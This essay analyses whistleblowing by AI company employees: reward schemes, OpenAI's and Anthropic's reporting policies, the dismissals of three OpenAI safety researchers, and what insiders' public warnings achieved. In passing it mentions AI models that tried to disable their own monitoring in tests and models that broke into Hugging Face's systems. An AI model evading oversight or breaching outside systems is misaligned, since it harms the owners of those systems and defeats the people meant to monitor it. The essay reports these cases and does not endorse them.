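Beri and Baker also recommend letting people report anonymously, through a lawyer or a secure website. All four people in their sample who sought anonymity got it at first, but two were later exposed. Anonymity is especially hard to keep in a small team. If only five people have seen a test result, a manager who learns that someone reported it has only five people to suspect, and may know which of them has complained before.

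Reporting anonymously can make retaliation harder to prove. A researcher who reported anonymously and then lost her job would need evidence that the company knew or suspected she was the source. Beri and Baker note that some whistleblowers may identify themselves for this reason, since others can then see how the employer treats them.

### Paying people who report

The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. By 2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold, or about $5 million each on average. But most people who send in a tip get nothing. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. (The awards mostly went to people who had reported in earlier years, so this is only a rough guide to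 anyone's chances.)

These totals don't show how many of the 444 would have reported without the money. Experiments are better evidence of that, and a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should get a larger share than the SEC pays, because they may be giving up unusually well-paid careers. They would keep the reward below the full penalty so that an employee and a company couldn't agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect a larger reward and split the difference.

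Rewards based on the SEC's percentages would be fairly small under today's AI laws. California's maximum penalty for breaking the main requirements of SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and 30 percent of that is $300,000. The penalty would have to be about $6.7 million for a 30 percent reward to match the roughly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. A whistleblower who reported a danger that breaks no law would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty.

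Some people worry that payment would weaken the moral motives that most whistleblowers seem to have. Wallmeier found conflicting evidence on this, and Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the costs. For people who expect to fail, I am less sure. The formula used earlier for the value of reporting was *pB* + *M* − *qC*, or the expected value of the result, plus the value of having spoken regardless, minus the expected cost of retaliation. If a successful report also earns a reward worth *W*, it becomes

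*p*(*B* + *W*) + *M* − *qC*

The person in the earlier example is certain to fail and has an *M* of 10 and, because of legal protection, an expected cost of 8. Without a reward, the total is 2, so they speak. A reward adds nothing to the total because *p* is still zero, but if the offer of money lowers *M* from 10 to 5, the total falls to −3 and they stay silent.

The effect reverses when success is reasonably likely. With a 20 percent chance of success, a *B* of 100 and a reward worth 50, the total rises from 22 to 27 even after the same loss of moral motivation. So rewards seem best suited to employees who can prove that a company broke a rule that carries a large penalty. They are a poor way to encourage warnings about the AI race. They could also make a whistleblower less believable, since Coxon's strongest reply to sceptics was that he had nothing left to gain.

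Rewards may also attract false reports, but Beri and Baker argue that these do little harm if the office can recognise them. If it can't, companies may expect fines whether or not they follow the rules, and have less reason to follow them. Critics quoted by Beri and Baker say the SEC has only 30 to 50 staff to sort good tips from bad ones. At the 2024 rate, each of them would handle about 500 to 800 tips a year. An AI office would also need staff who could understand a model's test results.

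The last of the ten recommendations is a service that advises people before they report. Without it, a researcher in California would have to work out for herself whether the law covers her job, whether the danger could hurt more than 50 people in a single incident, and whether the law protects reports to the person she plans to tell. If she gets one of these wrong, she may find out only after she has lost her job.

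## Company rules on raising concerns, and help from outside

An AI company can promise its employees more than the law requires. For example, it can accept reports about dangers even when no law has been broken, or protect the contractors that California's SB 53 doesn't cover. But a promise from an employer is harder to enforce than a statute. Employees who expect a report to achieve nothing also need to know what happens after they send it.

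### What a reporting channel needs

Take again the researcher who finds that somebody excluded the test runs in which a model tried to switch off its own monitoring. Suppose that person was her own manager. A useful reporting channel would give her several things:

1. Someone other than her manager receives the report and can investigate senior people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a nonprofit's survey of AI companies, describes a strong version, in which investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval.
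2. She can stay anonymous and still answer questions. An investigator who can't ask which runs she means may get nowhere.
3. She gets a reply by a fixed date. If the launch is in two days, a month of silence amounts to a refusal.
4. She learns what the investigator found and what the company did about it. Otherwise she may assume that nothing happened, and tell her colleagues so.
5. She can take the matter to the board if the managers handling her report are the ones who want the launch.
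6. The company publishes figures on how many reports it gets and what becomes of them.

The number of reports means little by itself. Five reports could mean that staff reported 5 percent of 100 problems or half of 10. It helps to know how many people reported anonymously, how many later complained of retaliation and how many left the company.

### What the companies have published

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of openness. At Level 0 a company reveals only that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it publishes evidence of how well the system works. The table shows where five companies stood in January 2026.

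| Company | Whistleblowing policy | Figures on reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Published in full | None |
| Anthropic | Published only for breaches of its safety framework | Some, informally, in a review with METR |
| Google DeepMind | Unpublished or in fragments | None |
| Meta | Unpublished or in fragments | None |
| xAI | Unpublished or in fragments | None |

OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its non-disparagement agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised that version because reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a 13-page policy that puts a compliance team in charge (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy covers contractors as well as employees, and investigators can question people who use its anonymous hotline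 without learning who they are. The policy also counts deliberately isolating someone as retaliation.

Under its new policy, OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two working days, assigns an investigator, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

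If the researcher with the excluded runs reports that her manager intentionally broke a testing policy, she has reported misconduct and should get an investigation. But if she reports only that the model seems unsafe, the review could end by finding that the right executive knew about the runs and chose to launch anyway.

The process is lighter because many safety concerns are disagreements about how much risk to accept, in which nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI asks employees to consider whether a decision they dislike was well-intentioned and properly debated, since "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This advice is reasonable for most decisions, but it offers little help to someone like David Robinson, who thought the whole culture was careless.

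AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. The policy wholly or partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent them. AIWI found no way to appeal the outcome of a report, and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with it. The policy also does not mention the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding where no statute applies.

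Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Unpublished policies cover other wrongdoing. Employees can report anonymously. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the officer responsible for the scaling policy, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. An employee who objects to a launch that both of these senior managers support would therefore have to report it to one of them. Anthropic also promises internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which no other frontier company had promised. It could reach Level 2 if it published the results.

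AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing its rules on raising concerns before a scandal or a regulator forced it to. That is mostly fair, although California's AI law, SB 53, took effect two weeks later.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, because people deciding whether to work there would also like to know how it treats employees who raise concerns. Publishing a policy shouldn't cost a company much either, since the steps for handling a complaint are not a trade secret. One company that AIWI did not name nevertheless answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

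AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders, and a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting a concern would achieve nothing or be a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said that managers automatically found out when an employee took the training on how to report. People who talk to a whistleblower charity may distrust their employers more than most employees do, so a company that doubts these findings should survey its own staff anonymously and publish the results.

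### Do internal reports prevent harm?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports had fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. Managers may therefore be wrong to see a rise in reports as a sign of trouble. Early reports could let a company fix a problem before a regulator or an injured customer discovers it.

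But this is a correlation, and managers who listen to their staff may both receive more reports and run more honest companies. If so, adding a hotline to a badly run company would help much less than the correlation suggests. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether internal reports prevent the harms that AI insiders fear most, because a company could launch a dangerous model without breaking any law, and nobody would sue unless something went wrong.

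AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third had uncovered more than 80 percent of the damage through their reporting channels. This suggests that reporting channels can help companies uncover fraud, but the finding may not apply to skipped safety tests, because skipping a test saves an AI company money, at least at first.

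Reporting internally can also be risky for the employee. According to AIWI, 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. The National Whistleblower Center, an American support group, generally advises against using internal channels.

That figure is compatible with internal reporting carrying a large extra risk of retaliation or none, depending on what share of whistleblowers report internally first. Most people do, and if 95 percent of all whistleblowers did, we would expect them to make up 95 percent of retaliation cases even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones. Among the federal employees in the 2010 survey, about 95 percent of those who reported had used an internal channel. But only about three quarters of the people who received SEC awards in 2021 had first tried to report internally. If that were the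 share among all whistleblowers, internal reporters would face about six times the risk of retaliation that other whistleblowers face.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

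OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

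On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory groups. In it, Korbak and colleagues gave each person's account:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's rules while the company was still writing its policies for an investigation without precedent.
- Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models easy to monitor. He had discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
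- Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident, because an executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She told the executive within minutes.

They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them, so they never had a chance to answer it.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described a disagreement about how staff may work with outside evaluators.

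The researchers don't deny that they worked closely with outsiders or that Wang opened the email, but they say this was part of their jobs or an honest mistake. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and improper system access as misconduct, so whether they broke it depends largely on what their managers had authorised. The policy doesn't specify who can authorise an employee to share information with an evaluator. If senior people supported Balesni's work, OpenAI's emails and meeting notes should show it.

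Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand an explanation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI withheld judgement because he didn't know what the three had shared or with whom. Nolan reports that Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

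The chilling effect the researchers feared is plausible, even though they have a grievance. Korbak's case may be especially discouraging because, by his account, he was doing an assigned job, not protesting. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which logs to read and which results look strange. An employee who has to clear every answer with a lawyer will probably volunteer less, even if nobody has told them to keep quiet.

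OpenAI could check for a chilling effect by comparing the reports it received before and after October. A fall in the total might only mean there were fewer problems. A sharp rise in the share of anonymous reports would be better evidence of fear.

### Why outsiders can't tell retaliation from discipline

An outsider might have to see the information that OpenAI is trying to protect in order to judge Korbak's dismissal. OpenAI also dismissed the safety executive who opposed AI erotica, in January 2026. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. To check that allegation, an outsider would need to know what the colleague experienced, which OpenAI has good reason to keep private.

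A high rate of dismissals among safety staff would not prove retaliation. Suppose that 10 percent of the employees who work with outside evaluators break a rule on sharing information in a given year, compared with 2 percent of everyone else, because they share more. If the company caught the same share of offenders in both groups and fired everyone it caught, it would fire employees who work with evaluators at five times the rate of everyone else without singling anyone out. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the useful comparison is with uncritical employees who broke the same rule. If the company fired eight of ten critics who shared a document without permission, but only two of ten other employees who did the same, retaliation would be a much better explanation.

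Only the company has those records, so the most useful rules are ones it adopts before a dispute begins. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. For each evaluation, a company could list what staff may share, with whom, and who can approve an exception in writing. It could also decide which breaches lead to a warning and which justify immediate dismissal. Accidentally clicking on an email should presumably be treated as much less serious than sending out a model's design.

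Before firing someone, the company could give them its reasons in writing and time to respond. Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, in a meeting that ended with a security guard taking his badge.

Before a company dismisses an employee who recently raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator, someone who reports to the board rather than to management could review the case. The reviewer could see the secret evidence, check how the company had treated other people who broke the same rule, and publish only a conclusion. Employees who expected to lose their jobs could file a safety report to buy time, but the review would delay a dismissal by only days or weeks, and the company could suspend their access in the meantime.

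### What companies are right to protect

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the company's safeguards. A detailed account of how a model escaped a test could help an attacker, and rivals who saw plans for a design that is harder to monitor might copy it. Well-meaning employees can misjudge what is safe to share. If doing safety work protected people from dismissal, confidentiality rules would be weakest for some of the employees with the most sensitive access.

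These reasons justify strict control over technical details, but not keeping the reporting policy or the number of reports secret, and they rarely justify refusing to tell an employee which rule they broke. I think OpenAI may well have had grounds for some of its decisions in October. But it could have told its remaining staff what kind of conduct it considered unacceptable without revealing what anyone had shared.

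Companies can also show evaluators sensitive material without releasing it. An evaluator could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the logs on the company's own computers, and have the company check the public report for secrets. The agreement would need to limit what the company could remove, or managers could delete embarrassing findings as well as those that are dangerous to publish.

### Help for people deciding whether to speak

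AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, even inside the company. The company's lawyers have to act in its interests, while an employee's own lawyer can give confidential advice on contracts, equity, which official to approach and which documents the employee may keep. Under OpenAI's policy, taking documents outside the company's computer systems counts as theft unless the law protects it, so an employee who copies files before getting advice may give the company a reason to fire them.

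The researcher with the excluded runs might first want to know whether she has found a real problem. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a service that puts such questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. She submits a question through a tool that uses Tor, software that hides a user's location. She and AIWI choose the experts together, and AIWI passes on their answers without naming her.

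She could ask, for instance, how to tell a software bug from a real attempt to disable monitoring when both produce the same error message. An expert can answer that without knowing which company or model she means. The answer will be less certain than if the expert could read the logs, and an unusual question might still identify her team. Given the October dismissals, she would be sensible to show the question to a lawyer before sending it.

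Psst.org, a nonprofit, helps people who are reluctant to be the first to speak up. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, it lets people store information in a secure digital safe, offers free legal support, and can connect people with similar concerns. If three researchers at one company each stored information about the same concern, they could find out about each other before any of them spoke publicly.

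Legal defence funds help with the cost of a dispute. AIWI's *LASST* describes an American fund that pays legal expenses for people who blow the whistle on the safety of AI systems. Current and former employees and contractors can apply, as can relatives, journalists and others who support a whistleblower. LASST's lawyers also give free confidential advice. But such funds choose their cases and decide how much to give, so employees can't count on a grant when deciding whether to speak.

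A grant for legal fees doesn't cover living expenses, either. A contractor who loses her contract may run out of savings long before a court hears her case, and bridging income could support her while she looks for work. A fund that paid each person $10,000 a month for nine months, or $90,000 in total, could support 20 people a year for $1.8 million, which is less than Daniel Kokotajlo alone thought he might lose.

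To make people less afraid of speaking, the fund would have to publish its conditions in advance and commit to paying anyone who met them. It should pay the same amount whether or not the warning succeeded, so nobody gained by exaggerating. It would also need to name its donors, because critics would otherwise suspect that opponents of AI were paying people to resign. Bridging income would help a worker on an H-1B visa less, because it wouldn't extend the time allowed for finding another sponsor.

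## What AI insiders' dissent has changed

A warning from an AI insider could end the practice it criticised (such as skipping a safety test), change the rules for all AI companies, or lower the risk of a catastrophe. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, OpenAI stopped asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it, but nobody can show that this made a dangerous model less likely. Nearly all the evidence is about practices and rules, because we have no good way to measure changes in the risk itself.

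### What makes a report effective

As Al-Thani and Wright (2026) explain in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, Near and Miceli call whistleblowing effective to the extent that the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the report. Other researchers use a looser definition that only requires the organisation to investigate or change a procedure, so an investigation that clears everyone still counts as a success.

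Near and Miceli see whistleblowing as a struggle for influence. They expect a report to work better when the person making it is credible and powerful, the evidence is clear, and the recipient can force a change, and worse when the organisation depends on the practice being reported. OpenAI could drop its non-disparagement agreements and lose almost nothing, but a company that stopped training more capable models would be giving up its main business. Their theory therefore predicts that insiders will find it much easier to change a contract than to slow the AI race.

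There is little evidence for this theory. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Near and Miceli called research on what makes whistleblowers effective "woefully absent". Fourteen years later, in *A Word to the Wise*, Miceli, Near and Dworkin still could not give whistleblowers specific tactical advice, because so few studies had compared tactics. A survey of 6,000 Norwegian employees, *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market* (2015), partly supports the theory. Employees' individual sources of power made little difference, but their position in the organisation and its institutional arrangements mattered.

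Norway also has some of the best data on how often ordinary reports work. In six surveys between 2008 and 2018, 36 to 59 percent of whistleblowers said their report had helped to put things right, according to *Whistleblowing in Norwegian working life 2018* (Trygstad and Ødegård, 2019). In the most recent survey, 52 percent of people who had seen something wrong reported it, and 39 percent of those who reported it said it helped. So about 20 of every 100 witnesses reported the problem and said it helped.

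These odds are based on the whistleblowers' own judgements. Their most common complaint was destructive management, which an employer can fix on its own. An AI researcher who wants a skipped test repeated could use similar odds as a starting point, but they don't help estimate the chance of stopping a race between companies.

Low success rates can also sustain themselves. Miceli and colleagues warn that when managers dismiss valid reports, employees report less, so managers correct even fewer problems.

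### Who brings corporate fraud to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using roughly 800 news articles about each to identify who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, auditors in 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7 percent. In health care, where employees can more often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they did so in 41 percent of cases.

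Insiders therefore matter a great deal in detecting fraud. But the study only covers frauds that became public, so we can't use it to estimate what share of employees' warnings succeed.

Dyck and colleagues' way of assigning credit is useful for AI cases. They wanted to identify whoever started a scandal, and they argue that an insider sometimes speeds up one that someone else has already started. In the Enron case, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower.

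### OpenAI's agreements and the whistleblower laws

The end of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements is the best-documented success by AI insiders. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one, and Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. About a week later, OpenAI released former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the company's retreat to the media coverage. The change came soon after the report and addressed exactly what people had complained about, and no other event that month explains it nearly as well. Kokotajlo shares the credit with the journalist and the former employees who talked to her.

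It is harder to tell how many of the 500 or more affected people benefited. According to AIWI, only five had publicly confirmed their release.

The effect on legislation is much less certain. AIWI writes that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but later in the same article calls the direct link unknown. The second statement fits the public evidence better. The federal bill addresses the problem that OpenAI's agreements made famous, but older US whistleblower laws also stop employees from signing away their rights, so the bill's drafters could have copied those laws without knowing about Kokotajlo. Sayidali and colleagues open their argument for the bill with his story, which at least shows that campaigners find it useful.

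Dates can help to test such claims. According to AIWI, Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, directly shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. But the European Commission proposed the first law in December 2020, and the British government published a draft of the second in May 2021, both months before Haugen went public. She may well have strengthened both laws or helped them pass, but she can't have been the reason legislators started work on them.

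Some of AIWI's other cases had more limited results. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. Jones was partly effective by Near and Miceli's definition.

### What followed Jacob Coxon's post

Coxon's resignation is the hardest case to judge because so much else happened in the same few months.

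| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June | Anthropic calls for the option to slow or pause AI development |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic announce that their models broke into outside systems |
| 28 July | AI employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face break-in |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises independent evaluators ongoing access |
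| By 12 September | Three senators back a joint AI safety bill |
| By 29 September | The US and China begin a dialogue on AI |
| 5 October | The New York City Council holds a hearing on AI |
| By 13 October | Six AI companies sign an accord with the White House |

Some apparent effects of the post began before it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reported Anthropic's call for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" in June, and Anthropic's chief executive signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. PBS reported that the break-ins had already drawn attention and that both companies had paused some evaluations before Coxon resigned. So Coxon can't have had much influence on the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Altman's promise came four days after the post, but METR's report on the break-in is a more likely cause, since it showed what outside evaluators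 could find when they had access.

Coxon also did not visibly change what the companies were doing. The day after his post, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described them as "full speed ahead, even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause".

The senators' bill is the most likely case of dissent having a large effect. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune backed legislation that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that creates a catastrophic risk. Cruz was an unlikely sponsor because he had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing the three together, and argues that Congress took him seriously because Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, confirmed his claims within hours.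 But it quotes none of the senators and offers little evidence beyond the order of events.

That order proves very little. According to the same article, one recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none. A Congress lasts two years, so that is about three bills every two weeks, and a new AI bill will often appear within days of any event. This bill is unusual for its sponsors. Four days is also very little time for senators from both parties to agree on a bill, so their staff had probably started work before the post. Coxon may have persuaded the senators to announce it sooner, or one of them to join. Dated drafts of the bill or an account from someone involved could help to settle this.

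The link between Coxon's resignation and New York City's hearing is better documented. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, urged AI whistleblowers to testify and asked Coxon to appear at the October hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). She probably would not have invited an unknown pretraining researcher if he had not resigned so publicly. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after her office warned that it could subpoena them. Any rules Coxon persuaded the council to adopt would also have limited reach.

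### Coxon or the break-ins?

Fortune points out that employees who resigned earlier made similar arguments but reached far fewer people. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon, who left the same company seven months later, drew more than 100 million views within days.

The break-ins happened between those two resignations, and they probably made people much more willing to believe that AI could escape human control. But Coxon's post also described the danger more plainly than Sharma's, and senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. With only two posts to compare, we can't separate these explanations.

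It may not make sense to ask what share of the effect was due to Coxon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three senators had a 5 percent chance of agreeing on a bill after the break-ins alone, a 3 percent chance after his resignation alone, and a 20 percent chance after both. Without the resignation, the chance would have been 15 points lower, and without the break-ins, 17 points lower. Those contributions add up to more than 20 points because each event increased the other's effect.

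Coxon would get no credit for exposing the danger under the rule that Dyck and colleagues used for fraud, because the companies had announced the break-ins themselves. That rule seems too harsh as a measure of influence. Many people had read about the break-ins in July without concluding that the people building these systems feared for everyone's lives, and Coxon told them so.

### Did the government respond to "Pacing the Frontier"?

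Two later events look like responses to *Pacing the Frontier*. The US and China had begun a dialogue on AI by the end of September, and six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House by mid-October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

However, the only evidence so far that the statement led to the talks is that it came first. Governments usually prepare such talks and agreements well in advance, and the break-ins gave both governments a reason to act regardless of the statement. A dialogue is also far from the technical tools that the signatories requested. Better evidence would be a budget for developing those tools, or an official document that cites the statement as a reason for the talks.

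The statement could still have had an indirect effect. More than a thousand people had signed it, so six weeks later it was harder to dismiss Coxon as one eccentric employee.

### Warnings with no visible result

Many warnings seem to have changed nothing. Geoffrey Hinton, who was far more famous than Coxon, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The News International lists him, Leike and Ilya Sutskever among the insiders whom Congress ignored. More than 60 senators attended private forums on AI, which produced a framework but no law.

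Anonymous reports have also had uneven results. After journalists revealed that Meta's internal rules let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. In AIWI's account, the April 2025 complaint about OpenAI's shortened safety evaluations drew no comparable response. The Meta case had a 200-page document and an obvious victim, which fits Near and Miceli's emphasis on evidence. Meta could also give up the practice without losing its business.

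Some of these apparent failures may have worked slowly. Hinton's warning, for example, could have made journalists and senators more willing to listen in 2026. But anyone can claim a delayed effect for any failed warning, and the claim is almost impossible to test. Near and Miceli avoid this problem by requiring that change come within a reasonable time, although by that standard a warning that worked after five years would also be a failure.

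### Ways that dissent can backfire

Companies may respond to dissent by becoming more secretive. In February 2026, insiders reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and find out which employees had seen the information. Such a tool makes it much harder for leakers to stay anonymous. But OpenAI also has commercial secrets to protect, so it might have pursued leaks even if nobody had complained about safety.

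Secrecy and threats can also fail to keep people quiet. Miceli and colleagues report strong evidence that threatening retaliation fails to deter many whistleblowers and leads some to go to journalists or other outsiders. A company that cracks down on internal critics could therefore have more leaks.

A dramatic warning might also encourage the race it is meant to stop. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that AI companies would soon have systems "that can hack anything". A frightened official could take that as a reason to slow down or to get such a system before a rival does. Critics quoted by Axios suspect that the companies benefit from talk of danger, because it raises their valuations and invites rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

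Another worry is that people may stop listening if insiders warn of a catastrophe every few months and none arrives. There is no sign of this in the figures so far, since the largest audience came after several years of warnings. It could still happen, especially if later resignations add nothing new.

### How low are the odds?

In August 2026, an insider predicting the reach of a resignation post would have looked at Leike's 6.1 million views and Sharma's 1 million. Even if we count only 100 million for Coxon, the three average about 36 million, almost six times the median. When results are this uneven, the average depends almost entirely on one case, and the typical case is a poor guide to it.

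Nobody seems to have predicted this outcome. Under Near and Miceli's theory, Leike would have been more likely to bring about change, because he led a team and had far more standing in the field than Coxon. Coxon's credibility came from colleagues who spoke up after he resigned, so he could not have counted on it.

We can't calculate a reliable success rate from this record. Fortune counted at least five notable departures and mass statements since 2023. If we take five and generously assume that one of them influenced legislation, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1 percent to about 70 percent. That interval also assumes the five are a representative sample, but they are the ones journalists noticed.

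I think "low odds" is too broad a description of what insiders face. It seems right for the chance that one person's warning prevents a catastrophe, but it is probably too pessimistic for an employee who has documents and wants the company to change something it can easily do without. A public warning about the whole industry will most likely have very little effect, with a small chance of a very large one. That large effect could be harmful or helpful, because a mistaken warning can also reach 100 million people.
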